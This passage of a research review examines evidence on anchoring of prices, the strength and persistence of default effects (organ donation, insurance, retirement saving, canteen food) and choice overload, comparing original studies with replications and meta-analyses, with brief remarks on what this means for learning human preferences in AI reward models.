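The evidence supports only a weaker form of the claim that people's starting prices are arbitrary. Threefold differences between people with high and low digits have not held up. A number that people may take for a suggestion, or whose origin is unclear, often shifts what they will pay by about 10% to 40%, and more for unfamiliar experiences than for ordinary goods. A number people know is random has little or no effect on what they will pay for a familiar product. Some of the remaining effect may be reasonable,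 since someone who doesn't know what a bottle of wine usually costs can learn from what another buyer paid.

### Do relative values hold steady?

Later researchers have mostly tested whether the starting price can be moved, so the evidence on relative values still comes largely from the original experiments. Some of those results are weak evidence of individual taste, because almost anyone would pay more for a wine described as rare and highly rated than for an average one.

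The noise experiments provide a better test. After pricing the long noises, the 90 students ranked five minutes of the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or dropping an ice cream. Their social security digits had changed the payment they demanded by more than $2 but had no significant effect on where they ranked the noise. In the experiment with rising and falling prices, students also chose between the noise and 30 seconds with a finger in a tightened vice. Of those who had started with the low price, 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% of those who had started with the high price. That difference was not significant either, but with 44 people, only a very large difference would have been.

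Students wanted more money for longer noises, but how much more depended on the prices they had already given. Those who priced the 100-second noise first asked for $3.78, and those who priced the ten-minute noise first asked for $5.16, so the price for a noise six times as long was only 1.4 times as high. Students who worked up from the shortest noise wanted $7.15 for the longest, and those who worked down from the longest wanted $2.01 for the shortest.

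The same thing happens without any anchor. In a study that Ariely's team cite, people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as others would pay to clean up all of them. In another, people priced household goods such as toilet paper and tuna, and the gap between the prices for two quantities was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both as when different people priced one each. People apparently know that more is better, but they need a comparison to decide how much it matters.

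### Rankings and amounts

Suppose the price a person states for an item is *a* × *v*, where *v* reflects a stable taste and *a* depends on the number she has just seen. If *a* rises from 1 to 3, all her prices triple but their order stays the same. A preference learner that uses only the order of her answers gets the same result, while one that uses the amounts is off by a factor of three.

In the original wine experiment, students with the highest digits offered $27.91 for the average wine, and those with the lowest offered $11.73 for the rare one. A learner that pooled these offers without tracking who made them could conclude that people prefer the average wine, when nearly every student ranked the rare one higher. Comparing each student's two offers would avoid this mistake, but it would not help a shopping assistant decide whether to buy the average wine for $20, because that depends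 on how much the student would pay. The assistant would buy the wine for the typical student with high digits and refuse for the typical student with low ones.

The reward models behind chatbots usually depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so anything that makes both answers seem better by the same amount cancels out.

However, a number seen beforehand can sometimes change how people rank two options. In the last of the original experiments, 59 people at Berkeley sampled the noise and a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Half of them first considered whether they would rather have a medium-sized drink of the mixture or one minute of noise, and the other half considered the same drink or three minutes of noise. They then chose between drinks of various sizes and noises of various lengths, with no money involved. On average, the first group preferred the noise to the drink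 if it lasted less than 82 seconds, and the second group if it lasted less than 162 seconds. Offered the drink or two minutes of noise, a typical member of the first group would therefore choose the drink, and a typical member of the second would choose the noise.

The experiment was small, and later attempts to anchor prices suggest that it may overstate the effect. But it shows that rankings are vulnerable when people must trade off unlike things, such as a more thorough answer against a longer wait. Deciding which of two equally long answers is clearer involves no such trade-off. People may even be unsure whether an experience is good or bad. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of this, even after sampling the experience.

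The ranking can also depend on whether people see the options together. Ariely and his co-authors describe a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. When each person saw only one candidate, the first got better ratings. When people saw both, they preferred the second, because the comparison showed them that 1,000 jobs was a small number. A learner that ranked the candidates by their separate ratings would get the opposite order from a learner that asked people to choose between them.

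## How strongly do pre-selected options steer people, and for how long?

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a new state and filling in a form about organ donation. One version made newcomers donors unless they opted out, and another made them donors only if they opted in. Either way, people could change their status with a click, but 82% were willing to donate under the opt-out rule and only 42% under the opt-in rule. Chile, Wales and several other places have since made donation the default.

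*Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) describes an older comparison in which people had real money at stake. In New Jersey, the default car insurance policy was cheap but limited the driver's right to sue after an accident, and drivers could pay extra for the full right. In Pennsylvania, the default policy included the full right, and drivers could give it up for a lower premium. In Pennsylvania, 75% of customers had the full right, compared with 20% in New Jersey. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, so the default may not explain the whole gap.

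### The average of 58 comparisons

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in rules, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83), or 0.63 after adjusting for similarity among results from the same article. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the opt-out rule raised the share of people who ended up with an option by an average of 27 percentage points. That is about twenty times the effect of the typical letter or reminder from the American nudge units.

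Results varied a great deal. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, no significant effect in ten and a significant reverse effect in two. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The variation is less surprising given how much the term "default" covers. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* notes that it applies both to a ticked box on a food delivery website and to a law that registers every citizen as an organ donor.

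The effect of a default also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024), in *Framing the Default*, mention a study of preventive health appointments in which people turned up more often under an opt-in rule than an opt-out one. People who ask for an appointment probably want it more than people who just don't cancel one.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people were buying something and somewhat smaller ones when the choice concerned the environment. They speculate that people hold their preferences about products less strongly. Results were much the same in field and laboratory experiments, and in studies with more than 1,000 people and smaller ones. Most of the variation remained unexplained after the team accounted for these and other features.

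The checks for publication bias are reassuring but weak. The trim-and-fill method added eight supposedly missing studies with larger effects than average, which raised d to 0.80. The team suggests that researchers may not bother to report another strong default effect. Egger's test showed no sign that small studies had larger effects. But when true effects vary this much, neither method can reliably distinguish missing studies from real differences between studies.

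Nobody seems to have published an estimate for defaults alone using a selection model or RoBMA, the methods that cut the estimated average effect of nudges almost to zero. The 2022 estimate for "structure" nudges mixes defaults with other changes, and the 2026 analysis on Replication Index pools nudges of every kind. A smaller meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, gives an average of 0.58 for 14 default effects (interval 0.17 to 1.00). Replications give a firmer idea of the size.

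### The organ-donor form again

Chandrashekar and colleagues ran a preregistered online replication of the organ-donor experiment with 1,920 Americans. About three quarters of them saw the original versions of the form. The rest saw a version in which consent would lapse after three years, which made no significant difference.

Among those who saw the original versions, 73.5% agreed to donate under the opt-out rule and 62.5% under the opt-in rule. The odds ratio was 1.67 (95% interval 1.27 to 2.19), compared with 5.93 (2.48 to 14.20) in the original study. The effect is real, but the gap was 11 percentage points instead of 40. By the usual conversion, the new odds ratio corresponds to a d of about 0.28, less than half the average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found.

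When nothing was pre-selected, 69.7% of people agreed to donate. Compared with that, a pre-selected "No" lowered consent by about seven percentage points, and a pre-selected "Yes" raised it by about four, though that increase was small enough to be due to chance. The original experiment had a similar pattern, with the consent rate on the blank form much closer to the rate for a pre-selected "Yes" than for a pre-selected "No".

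Publication bias could explain much of the gap between the replication and the meta-analysis. If the true effect were 0.28 and journals printed only significant positive results from studies with 50 people per group, the published average would be about 0.52. However, many of the published studies tested something other than a pre-ticked box on an imaginary form, and we have no reason to expect the same effect in all of them.

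*The effects of default nudges on promoting approval of welfare cuts* found a similar gap when it tested whether employees would accept a cut in their benefits. Agreement was 55.1% under an opt-in rule and 65.6% under an opt-out rule, an odds ratio of 1.56. It may be reasonable to expect a shift of about ten percentage points from a pre-selected answer that people can change with a click, at least when opinion is fairly divided.

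### "Do NOT notify me"

After the donor form, the same 1,920 people said whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys, a question from a 2002 experiment by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse. Half saw the statement "Notify me about more health surveys" beside the "Yes" and "No" buttons. The other half saw "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys," so anyone who wanted to hear about them had to click "No". The table gives the share whose answers counted as agreeing to notification.

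| Statement | Default: no notification | Nothing pre-selected | Default: notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | 88.6% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | 33.6% | 25.3% | 27.6% |

Across both wordings, the default made almost no difference, with 61.1% agreeing under the opt-in rule and 60.5% under the opt-out rule. In the original study, the odds ratio for the default was 4.31, based on only 235 people in six groups. The wording had no significant effect in the original, but it changed agreement by 63 percentage points in the replication.

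Half of the participants also answered a question about whether they wanted more information on organ donation, again in two wordings. This time the wording had the opposite effect. 25% accepted the information when the statement was "Send me more information about organ donation," but 65% apparently accepted it when the statement began "Do NOT send me".

Chandrashekar's team explains the reversal with Wedell's idea that people weigh the differences between options more heavily when choosing than when rejecting. The positive wording therefore made people choose health surveys, which were popular, more often and information about organ donation, which was unpopular, less often.

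Misreading is a simpler explanation. For the health surveys, 92% of people clicked "Yes" to the positive statement and 71% clicked "Yes" to the negative one. For the information on organ donation, the figures were 25% and 35%. The topic affected how often people clicked "Yes" much more than the word "NOT" did, even though "NOT" reverses what "Yes" means.

Suppose the positive wording shows what people really wanted, and 77% of those who saw the negative wording answered as if the "NOT" were missing. Then 73% should have clicked "Yes" to the negative statement about surveys and 36% to the negative statement about organ donation. The actual figures were within two percentage points of these predictions. A single assumption accounts for both large effects, even though they run in opposite directions.

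Three quarters of people could plausibly have overlooked the word in capitals, because the form made that mistake easy. Just above the statement was a question about whether people would be interested in being notified, with an explanation that the researchers would contact them if so. Someone answering that question would click "Yes" if they wanted to be notified, regardless of the statement below it.

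The replicators consider confusion unlikely, partly because the original experiment used the same double negatives and still found a default effect. This is some evidence against confusion, but the original experiment was so small that its estimates are very uncertain. The replicators also note that consent under the negative wording was similar whatever the default. This is not evidence against misreading, because all three versions contained the same confusing word.

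If most people misread the negative statement, the combined result is weak evidence about defaults. The positive statement is a fairer test, and there the default had an odds ratio of about 1.7, almost the same as for organ donation, though the result is only borderline significant. About nine in ten people wanted the notifications anyway, so the difference between the defaults was less than five percentage points. The evidence on the second question is unclear because the paper's abstract reports no default effect, but its results section gives 50% acceptance under the opt-out rule and 37% under the opt-in rule.

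The wording of the negative statement is a more serious problem than the default for someone trying to learn what people want. A pre-selected answer changed the choices of perhaps one person in ten, while the word "NOT" may have reversed the recorded answers of most people who saw it, even though their wishes may not have changed.

### Choosing or rejecting a current job

Chandrashekar and Fillon tested defaults and wording together in choices between two options. Their 1,072 participants compared a job that paid $600 a week and gave 20 days' holiday with one that paid $630 and gave 10 days. Some participants imagined that they already had one of the jobs, which was pre-selected as their answer, and others imagined that they had no job. Half said which job they would choose, and the other half said which they would reject.

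People ended up with the job with the longer holiday 69% of the time when they chose a job and 54% when they rejected one. The default, which was the job they already had, mattered less, and only when it was the better-paid job. Among people who were choosing, about 76% took the job with the longer holiday if they had no current job, compared with 61% if they already had the better-paid one. Already having the job with the longer holiday did not make people more likely to pick it. If anything, the share was slightly lower, at 70%.

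The second problem was a choice between a medicine that cost $20 a month and was taken six times a week and one that cost $50 and was taken once a week. The default had no clear effect, but the wording did. Of the people asked to choose a medicine, 75% ended up with the cheaper one, compared with 58% of those asked to reject one. If about a third of the people asked to reject an option had instead named the one they preferred, it would produce gaps of roughly this size in both problems. Chandrashekar and Fillon acknowledge that people are rarely asked to reject things and may have been surprised by the request.

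Status quo bias is a preference for the option people already have. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 by presenting people with the same options but describing one as the current arrangement only to some of them. Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of their problems in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans (*Revisiting the status quo bias*, 2021). They found strong support for the bias in decisions about a budget, an investment portfolio and a job at a college, but not in the choice of a car's colour.

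The colour result may depend on whether people already know what they want. Most people can picture a red car and a blue one and know which they like, but few already know how they would divide a budget. One colour problem is not enough to establish this, though.

### What people actually eat

Most of these experiments used imaginary choices. Food studies provide better evidence about behaviour because canteens and restaurants can change the standard meal and count what people take. *A Meta-Analysis Assessing the Effectiveness of Demand-Side Interventions for Sustainable Food Consumption* (2026), by Paul Lohmann and others, combined 306 effects from 110 articles on sustainable eating and food waste. It included only studies of real behaviour or choices with real consequences.

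The average effect was small, and changes to defaults and to which foods were available accounted for much of it. Their effects held up after a correction for severe publication bias that considerably reduced the estimates for other interventions. Busch (2026), in *Small on average*, quotes Lohmann as saying that many types of intervention moved closer to zero after the correction. The group of interventions that held up also includes changes to portion sizes, so the result is not a corrected estimate for defaults alone, but it is the best sign so far that the effect of defaults would hold up after such a correction.

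Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a separate meta-analysis of 78 attempts to reduce meat eating in canteens and restaurants. The 12 that changed the default cut meat consumption by 54% on average, and no other type of nudge with available evidence had a significant effect.

A 2025 overview of earlier reviews, *Comparing the impact and mechanistic pathways of micro-environmental interventions*, cites a review which found that defaults led people to select healthier food but had less clear effects on what they ate. Someone who accepts the vegetables that come with a meal may not want them, and may leave them on the plate.

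### Why do people stay with the default?

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people stick with defaults: changing the default takes effort, people take it as a recommendation, and it becomes the point from which they judge gains and losses. Each implies something different about what we can learn from someone who keeps the default.

If someone keeps a default because changing it takes effort, the choice shows only that they did not think a change was worth the trouble. If one click would change it, they are probably close to indifferent or were not paying attention, but if changing it is harder, they may have a strong preference and still not act on it. Chile, for example, at one point replaced a tick box for opting out of organ donation with a requirement for a notarised statement. Someone who stayed on the register after that may have wanted to leave it, but not enough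 to visit a notary.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge the extent to which each of the three mechanisms was likely to be at work in each study. Effects were not larger in studies where the default was judged harder to change. But few of the studies made opting out difficult, so this comparison is weak evidence about cases like Chile's. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's problem descriptions ruled out switching costs, and people still preferred the status quo, which suggests that effort is not the only cause.

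People can also take a default as advice. Chandrashekar and Fillon describe an experiment with products such as music keyboards, in which the default lost its influence when people learned that the seller was in financial trouble and might go out of business. They apparently stopped treating it as a recommendation once they had reason to suspect the seller's motives. In the meta-analysis, defaults had larger effects when the raters thought people would see them as recommendations.

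On this explanation, the default changes a person's beliefs about which option is better, but not her values. Someone who trusts her employer may keep the default pension because she thinks an expert chose it. Her choice is then evidence of her trust as much as of her preference for that pension, and she might choose differently if she knew the employer had picked it at random.

Disclosing the purpose of a default does not seem to weaken it. In the experiment on benefit cuts, 70.6% of employees agreed when the opt-out form disclosed the default's purpose, compared with 65.6% when it did not. This result fits the idea that people take defaults as advice, though disclosure may also have made the employer seem more honest. It is hard to explain if defaults work mainly because people don't notice them.

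The third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In the example of the two jobs, suppose a person counts losses double and values the extra ten days' holiday at *v* dollars a week. If she has the job with the longer holiday, she will switch only if $30 is more than 2*v*, so *v* must be below $15. If she has the better-paid job, she will switch only if *v* is more than 2 × $30, or $60. She therefore keeps whichever job she starts with if *v* is between $15 and $60.

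This comes closest to a constructed preference, because the starting point changes how much each option is worth to her. We can infer from her keeping her job that *v* lies within a certain range, but not which job she would take if she had neither.

The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. In the meta-analysis, defaults that people were likely to see as the status quo had larger effects, but this relationship was only marginally significant in a stricter analysis. Loss aversion predicts that having either job in Chandrashekar and Fillon's experiment should make people more likely to keep it, but only the better-paid job had that effect. People may also reasonably assume they know more about a job they already have, such as whether they get on with their colleagues.

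Xiao and colleagues cite a survey of about 1,500 electricity customers in which around 60% preferred their existing combination of price and reliability, whatever it was. Loss aversion could explain this, but so could experience, since a household with frequent power cuts may already have adapted to them.

Several mechanisms may operate at once, and the size of a default effect does not tell us which is responsible.

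### Does the effect on retirement saving last?

Retirement saving is the best place to study how long a default's effect lasts, because employers keep records for years. In the United States, many employees put part of their salary into a retirement account called a 401(k), and the employer often contributes too. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs up new staff unless they opt out. Some plans also raise employees' contributions every year, usually by 1% of salary, unless they decline.

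*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced one or both of these policies between 2005 and 2011. The policies applied only to new staff, so the study compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. It converted each person's savings into the constant contribution rate that would have built up the same amount by the time they left the firm.

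Following early studies, the researchers first projected contributions from the first year and assumed that 85% of employees would accept the automatic increases. By this method, the policies seemed to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income across the nine firms. The estimate fell to 0.6% of income when the researchers accounted for what happened later.

The next table shows where the savings went, using estimates that do not adjust for differences in pay, age and other characteristics between the two groups of staff.

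| Policy introduced | Projected from first year | With later choices and forfeited employer money | After withdrawals too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment (4 firms) | 2.0% of income | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Automatic increases (2 firms) | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Both together (3 firms) | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Adjusting for those differences gives final effects of 0.6%, 0.2% and 0.8% of income. The 0.6%, from the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, is an increase of about a fifth over what earlier hires saved.

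Part of the effect disappeared because earlier hires, who had to sign up for themselves, increased their contributions more quickly than people the firm had enrolled. At one firm with a default of 5% of salary, automatic enrollment initially raised average contributions, including the employer's, by 2.3% of income, but the gap had shrunk to 0.6% by the end of the first year. More of the automatically enrolled staff were still saving, so the small gap probably means that the default also kept some people from choosing a higher rate.

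Employees were also less passive than economists had assumed. At the firms with only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees who stayed for five years changed their contribution at least twice after their fourth month, and a third changed it at least three times.

Employees resisted the automatic increases even more. In a wider sample of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Some of the rest had already reached the maximum rate for automatic increases, so they weren't necessarily refusing to save more. Many of the accepted increases made little difference, because employees without automatic increases raised their contributions at a similar pace.

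Acceptance rates are higher at Vanguard, an investment company that runs many such plans. It reports about 63% for each of the first two increases and 60% for the third. When Choi and colleagues assumed rates like these, the final effect rose to 0.9% of income at firms that added automatic increases and 1.1% at firms that introduced both policies, still far below the early projections.

The remaining losses arise when employees leave their firm, and have less to do with whether people keep a default. Depending on the firm, between 43% and 90% of new staff left within five years. Many left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, which took more than three years at four of the firms. On leaving, employees withdrew an average of 42% of their savings in cash. Automatic enrolment had created many small accounts, and firms could close those that held less than $1,000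 and send the owner a cheque.

Automatic enrolment had a lasting effect on whether employees took part, but a much smaller effect on their final savings. Over five years of contributions, it reduced the share of employees who saved nothing by about 25 percentage points. Once the team counted forfeited contributions and withdrawals, the reduction was only 12 points.

Nine firms are a small sample, and most other countries make it harder to withdraw retirement savings early. In Britain, opting out did not become significantly more common as the minimum default contribution rose from 2% to 5% and then 8% of pay. But over that period, people who opted out also gave up a growing contribution from their employer.

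Choi and colleagues cite research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that workers who had been automatically enrolled in a savings plan were less likely than others to save in their next job if they had to sign up themselves. If the default had given them a lasting wish to save, we would expect the opposite. They may have felt less need to sign up because they already had some savings, in which case the first default affected the timing of their saving more than how much they wanted to save.

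## Do people choose less, or less happily, when there are more options?

The best-known evidence that extra options put people off buying comes from a tasting table in an upmarket Californian grocery store. In a study published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper displayed either six or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. Collins (2014) recounts in *Not the jam study again* that 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. But nearly 30% of those who stopped at the six jams bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the 24.

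In the laboratory, Iyengar and Lepper had people choose from six or 30 exotic chocolates. People choosing from 30 enjoyed it more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among people choosing from six. As payment for taking part, 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of the group who had seen six. In another study, people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

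The jam study's design has several weaknesses. Only 249 shoppers stopped at the table, according to *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010). If about as many people walked past each display, the result is a comparison of roughly 30 buyers with four or five. The experimenters changed the display for the whole shop at once instead of assigning shoppers individually, so a busy hour could have affected a whole group. The coupon was good for any jam of the brand, so shoppers who had seen only six could still buy another flavour.

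Shoppers also decided for themselves whether to stop, so the large display may have attracted more people who were just curious. That would lower the share of people who bought after stopping, without anyone feeling overloaded. But it can't explain most of the gap, because the gap remains when everyone who walked past is counted. Of every 100 people who did, about 12 bought a jar when there were six jams and about two when there were 24.

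### Jams, chocolates and jelly beans again

Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upmarket German supermarket with 504 people, twice as many as in the original. The effect size (d) was 0.02, compared with 0.77 in the original California study. Greifeneder repeated the chocolate study with 80 people and found no significant difference between small and large sets. His estimate was −0.20, so people did slightly better with more chocolates, whereas the original effect was 0.88 in the other direction. A version with jelly beans also failed to replicate the effect (−0.27, 66 people).

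The replicators acknowledged small differences in procedure. Germans might also respond to variety differently from Americans, but Scheibehenne and colleagues found no cultural difference when they ran closely matched experiments in both countries. *Is less always more?* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that their series tested 598 people choosing restaurants, charities and music. In six of the seven comparisons, d was between −0.31 and −0.04. It was 0.39 in the other, a charity experiment in which people apparently knew they would have to justify their choice.

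### An average of almost zero

The 2010 meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. On average, the small sets had seven options and the large ones 34. Most experiments measured either whether people chose anything or how satisfied they were with their choice. A positive effect size (d) meant that people did worse with more options, such as by being less likely to choose or less satisfied. The average effect size was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.12).

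The results varied more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the team's estimates put 95% of them between about −0.66 and 0.70. But a few extreme experiments produced most of that spread. When the team removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero, and the share of the variation that sampling error could not explain fell from 68% to 22%.

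Sixteen of the 29 manuscripts in the collection were unpublished. After the team adjusted for other features of the studies, published results were 0.27 higher than unpublished ones, which suggests some publication bias. Older results were also higher than recent ones.

Some of the team's decisions may have lowered the average. They entered seven results as zero because the original papers reported only that the difference was not significant. They also counted eating more as a benefit of variety, though people who eat more have not necessarily chosen more happily. The most extreme result in the collection (−1.89) came from 18 people who ate more jelly beans when a neatly arranged display offered 24 kinds instead of six. But these decisions affected only some of the results, and the average stayed close to zero when the team later dropped the most contested results.

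### Does the average hide opposite effects?

Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman objected in 2010 that the average mixes situations that should produce overload with situations that should not. Several experiments in the collection had compared the two kinds of situation directly.

| Choice | More demanding condition | d | Less demanding condition | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | No ideal chocolate in mind | 0.72 | Ideal chocolate in mind | −0.36 |
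| Coffees | Unfamiliar with coffee | 0.64 | Familiar with coffee | 0.09 |
| Chocolates | Under time pressure | 1.21 | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| Pencils | Six attributes described | 0.81 | One attribute described | −0.12 |
| MP3 players | Nine attributes described | 0.54 | Four attributes described | −0.28 |
| Jelly beans | Pick one, then decide whether to buy | 0.22 | Decide whether to buy, then pick one | −0.67 |

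All six differences are in the expected direction, and some are large. But each estimate is based on at most 80 people, and the time-pressure estimates on about 20 each. Going by the variances in the meta-analysis, the differences are between 1.3 and 2.5 standard errors from zero. Together they would be strong evidence if we knew that nobody had left similar experiments with disappointing results unpublished.

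Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, then combined 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that affect overload:

- **Choice-set complexity** concerns the options themselves. Choosing is easier when one option is clearly the best.
- **Task difficulty** concerns the circumstances, such as a time limit.
- **Preference uncertainty** is high when people don't know the products or what they want from them.
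- **Decision goal** is whether people intend to choose something or are only browsing.

They reported that having more options had a significant overall effect once they accounted for these conditions, and said this contradicted the earlier meta-analysis.

The two results can both be right, because the meaning of an "overall effect" depends on how the analyst codes the conditions. Chernev's own three experiments on ideal options, published in 2003, show how. People without an ideal in mind had effects of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.47, which average 0.59. People with one had effects of −0.36, −0.33 and −0.28, which average −0.32. An analyst can fit the equation

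effect = *b* + *c* × *x*

where *x* is 1 for people without an ideal and −1 for people with one. Then *b* is 0.13, the plain average of the two groups, and *c* is 0.46. If she instead codes people with an ideal as *x* = −1 and people without one as 0, *b* becomes 0.59. The data and predictions are identical, but *b* now describes only the people who ought to suffer from overload.

She could also reverse the sign of every result from a condition where the theory predicts that more is better. The −0.32 then counts as 0.32 in the theory's favour, and the average of the two groups is 0.46. That average measures how well the theory predicts who gains and who loses from extra options, not whether extra options harm people on average.

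Reversing signs is risky if the analyst sees the results first. A typical comparison in the 2010 collection had 80 people, which gives a standard error of about 0.22. If every true effect were zero and the analyst made every result positive, the average would still be about 0.18. Experimenters who vary the time limit can state their prediction in advance. But when a study varied none of the four conditions, someone has to judge afterwards how difficult or complex its task was.

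### Who ought to feel overloaded?

In *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) say they originally left out people with prior preferences and people under time pressure, but added them because the journal's reviewers, including one of their three critics, asked them to. Without these groups, the average effect size over the remaining 56 comparisons was 0.04. It was 0.07 when the team also removed other disputed conditions, and 0.03 when they removed only their own experiments.

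The highest of these averages, 0.14, came from the 37 comparisons that remained when the team excluded their own experiments and everyone with prior preferences, expertise or a time limit. The 95% interval still included zero, but 37 small comparisons can't rule out a weak effect.

Their best argument is about preference uncertainty. In 58 of the 63 original comparisons, participants had no strong preferences or expertise, because the experimenters had deliberately chosen unfamiliar products. If uncertainty were enough to cause overload, the average effect should have been well above zero. The meta-analysis found that people who knew what they wanted benefited from more options, by about half a standard deviation relative to everyone else, but this doesn't mean that people who don't know what they want are worse off with more.

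Other proposed conditions have similar problems. One experiment found that a larger range lowered satisfaction only when the products were not sorted into categories, but most of the studies that found no overload hadn't sorted their products either. None of the studies in the collection that tested this confirmed that a large range is worse for people who always look for the best option than for those who accept one that is good enough.

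Böckenholt later reanalyzed the data with Blakeley McShane in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (2017). Their model accounts for how results from the same paper, study or group of people tend to resemble each other. Treating such results as independent makes an average look more certain than it is. McShane and Böckenholt found that overload varied substantially with the four conditions and with which of six outcomes the experimenters measured, and that the conditions and outcomes seemed to interact.

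This undermines part of the 2015 analysis, which concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching to another option were interchangeable measures of overload. Meurer's thesis, which combined 112 results from 13,156 people, also found that the effects differed between outcomes and were largest for regret and for how complex the choice seemed. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that studies consistently find that the number of options affects how difficult people find choosing. So people often find it harder to choose from a large range, but that doesn't reliably stop them choosing or make them like what they choose less.

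### A best number that moves

*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) offers another explanation for the conflicting results. Extra options improve the chance of a good match but take more effort to compare, so satisfaction may rise to a peak and then fall as options are added. If the number of options at the peak differs from person to person, an experiment that compares only two set sizes can find either benefit or harm.

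Suppose that having *n* jams to choose from adds 6√*n* to a shopper's satisfaction, and that the effort of comparing them subtracts *n* if she is new to jam. Her satisfaction, 6√*n* − *n*, is highest with nine jams. It is 8.7 with six and 5.4 with 24. Comparing is easier for someone who knows jam well, so the effort subtracts only 0.6*n*. Her satisfaction is highest with 25 jams, and it rises from 11.1 with six to 15.0 with 24. Researchers comparing six jams with 24 would see overload among newcomers and the opposite among experts, and might see no effect in a mixed group.

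Zhang and Xu looked for signs of such a peak in existing studies. They worked out that if the peak differs between studies, results should disagree most in experiments with medium-sized sets, where some people are past their peak and others haven't reached it. That pattern should not appear if satisfaction only rises or only falls with the number of options. They found the pattern, and conclude that overload exists and that the best number of options depends on the circumstances.

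This is an ingenious use of experiments that were not designed to find a peak, but it is indirect. Scheibehenne and colleagues had found almost no curve when they plotted effects against the size of the large set, although a peak whose position varies across studies would be hard to see in such a plot. Small samples or selective publication might also scatter the results unevenly. An experiment that varied the number of options in small steps within one setting would be more convincing.

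*Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) varied the number of mugs on offer from four to 24. Participants rated each mug as if they were thinking of buying it, then answered questions about the choice. The number of mugs accounted for 25% of the variation in how confused people felt, 15% in how overwhelmed they felt and 13% in how satisfied they were. The effects on people's feelings were clear, but the purchase was imaginary. Nobody seems to have published a large direct replication of the jam study in 2025 or 2026.

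### Four products in a message

The largest experiment with real purchases took place on Alibaba's Chinese shopping platforms. In *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, Long, Sun and colleagues (2024) varied how many products an automated message recommended to 1.6 million consumers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, the message went to customers who had asked a seller about a product but had not bought it within five minutes. It always showed that product first, either alone or followed by one, two or three similar ones that an algorithm had picked.

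Customers were most likely to buy something when the message showed two products. When it showed three or four, fewer clicked and fewer bought. The drop was larger for expensive items and on workdays. It was also larger for beauty products, electronics, and food and drink than for clothing.

This fits both the definition of choice overload and Zhang and Xu's peak, although two is surprisingly low for a peak. Long and colleagues suggest that customers expected to regret a wrong choice and avoided the work of comparing. About two thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who didn't start looking, so the effort of comparing products in detail can't have worn them out.

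A message with four products may also have looked more like an advertisement than a reply to the customer's question, or the extra products may have drawn her attention away from the one she asked about. Either would reduce sales even if she didn't find the choice difficult.

An experiment of this size can also detect differences too small to matter to most customers. If the four versions went to equal groups and 5% of people bought something, a gap of 0.1 percentage points would be statistically significant. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the number of recommendations has some effect in this setting than that overload has a large one.

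People can click on a smaller share of a longer list without being overloaded, because they may want only a couple of items. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) analysed 3.4 million recommendations from an academic search service and found that people clicked on a smaller share of them when the list was longer. The paper suggests that users might quickly feel overloaded. But people clicked on twice as many articles when they saw ten as when they saw one, so longer lists led them to more articles even though the share they clicked on fell to a fifth of what it was with one.

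Evidence from shops that have reduced their range provides little support for a general rule either. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite a few cases in which sales rose and many in which they fell or stayed the same. A grocer who cuts 24 jams to six has no good reason to expect higher sales. A shorter list is more worth trying when customers know little about the products, have many features to compare and are in a hurry. Even then, the evidence comes mostly from small experiments, so the shop would have to test it on its own customers.

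### Is it a mistake to walk away?

Classical choice theory includes a rule called regularity, which says that adding an option should never make an existing one more popular. Buying nothing counts as an option, and in the jam study its share rose from about 70% to 97%. This result would be striking evidence against the rule if it had replicated.

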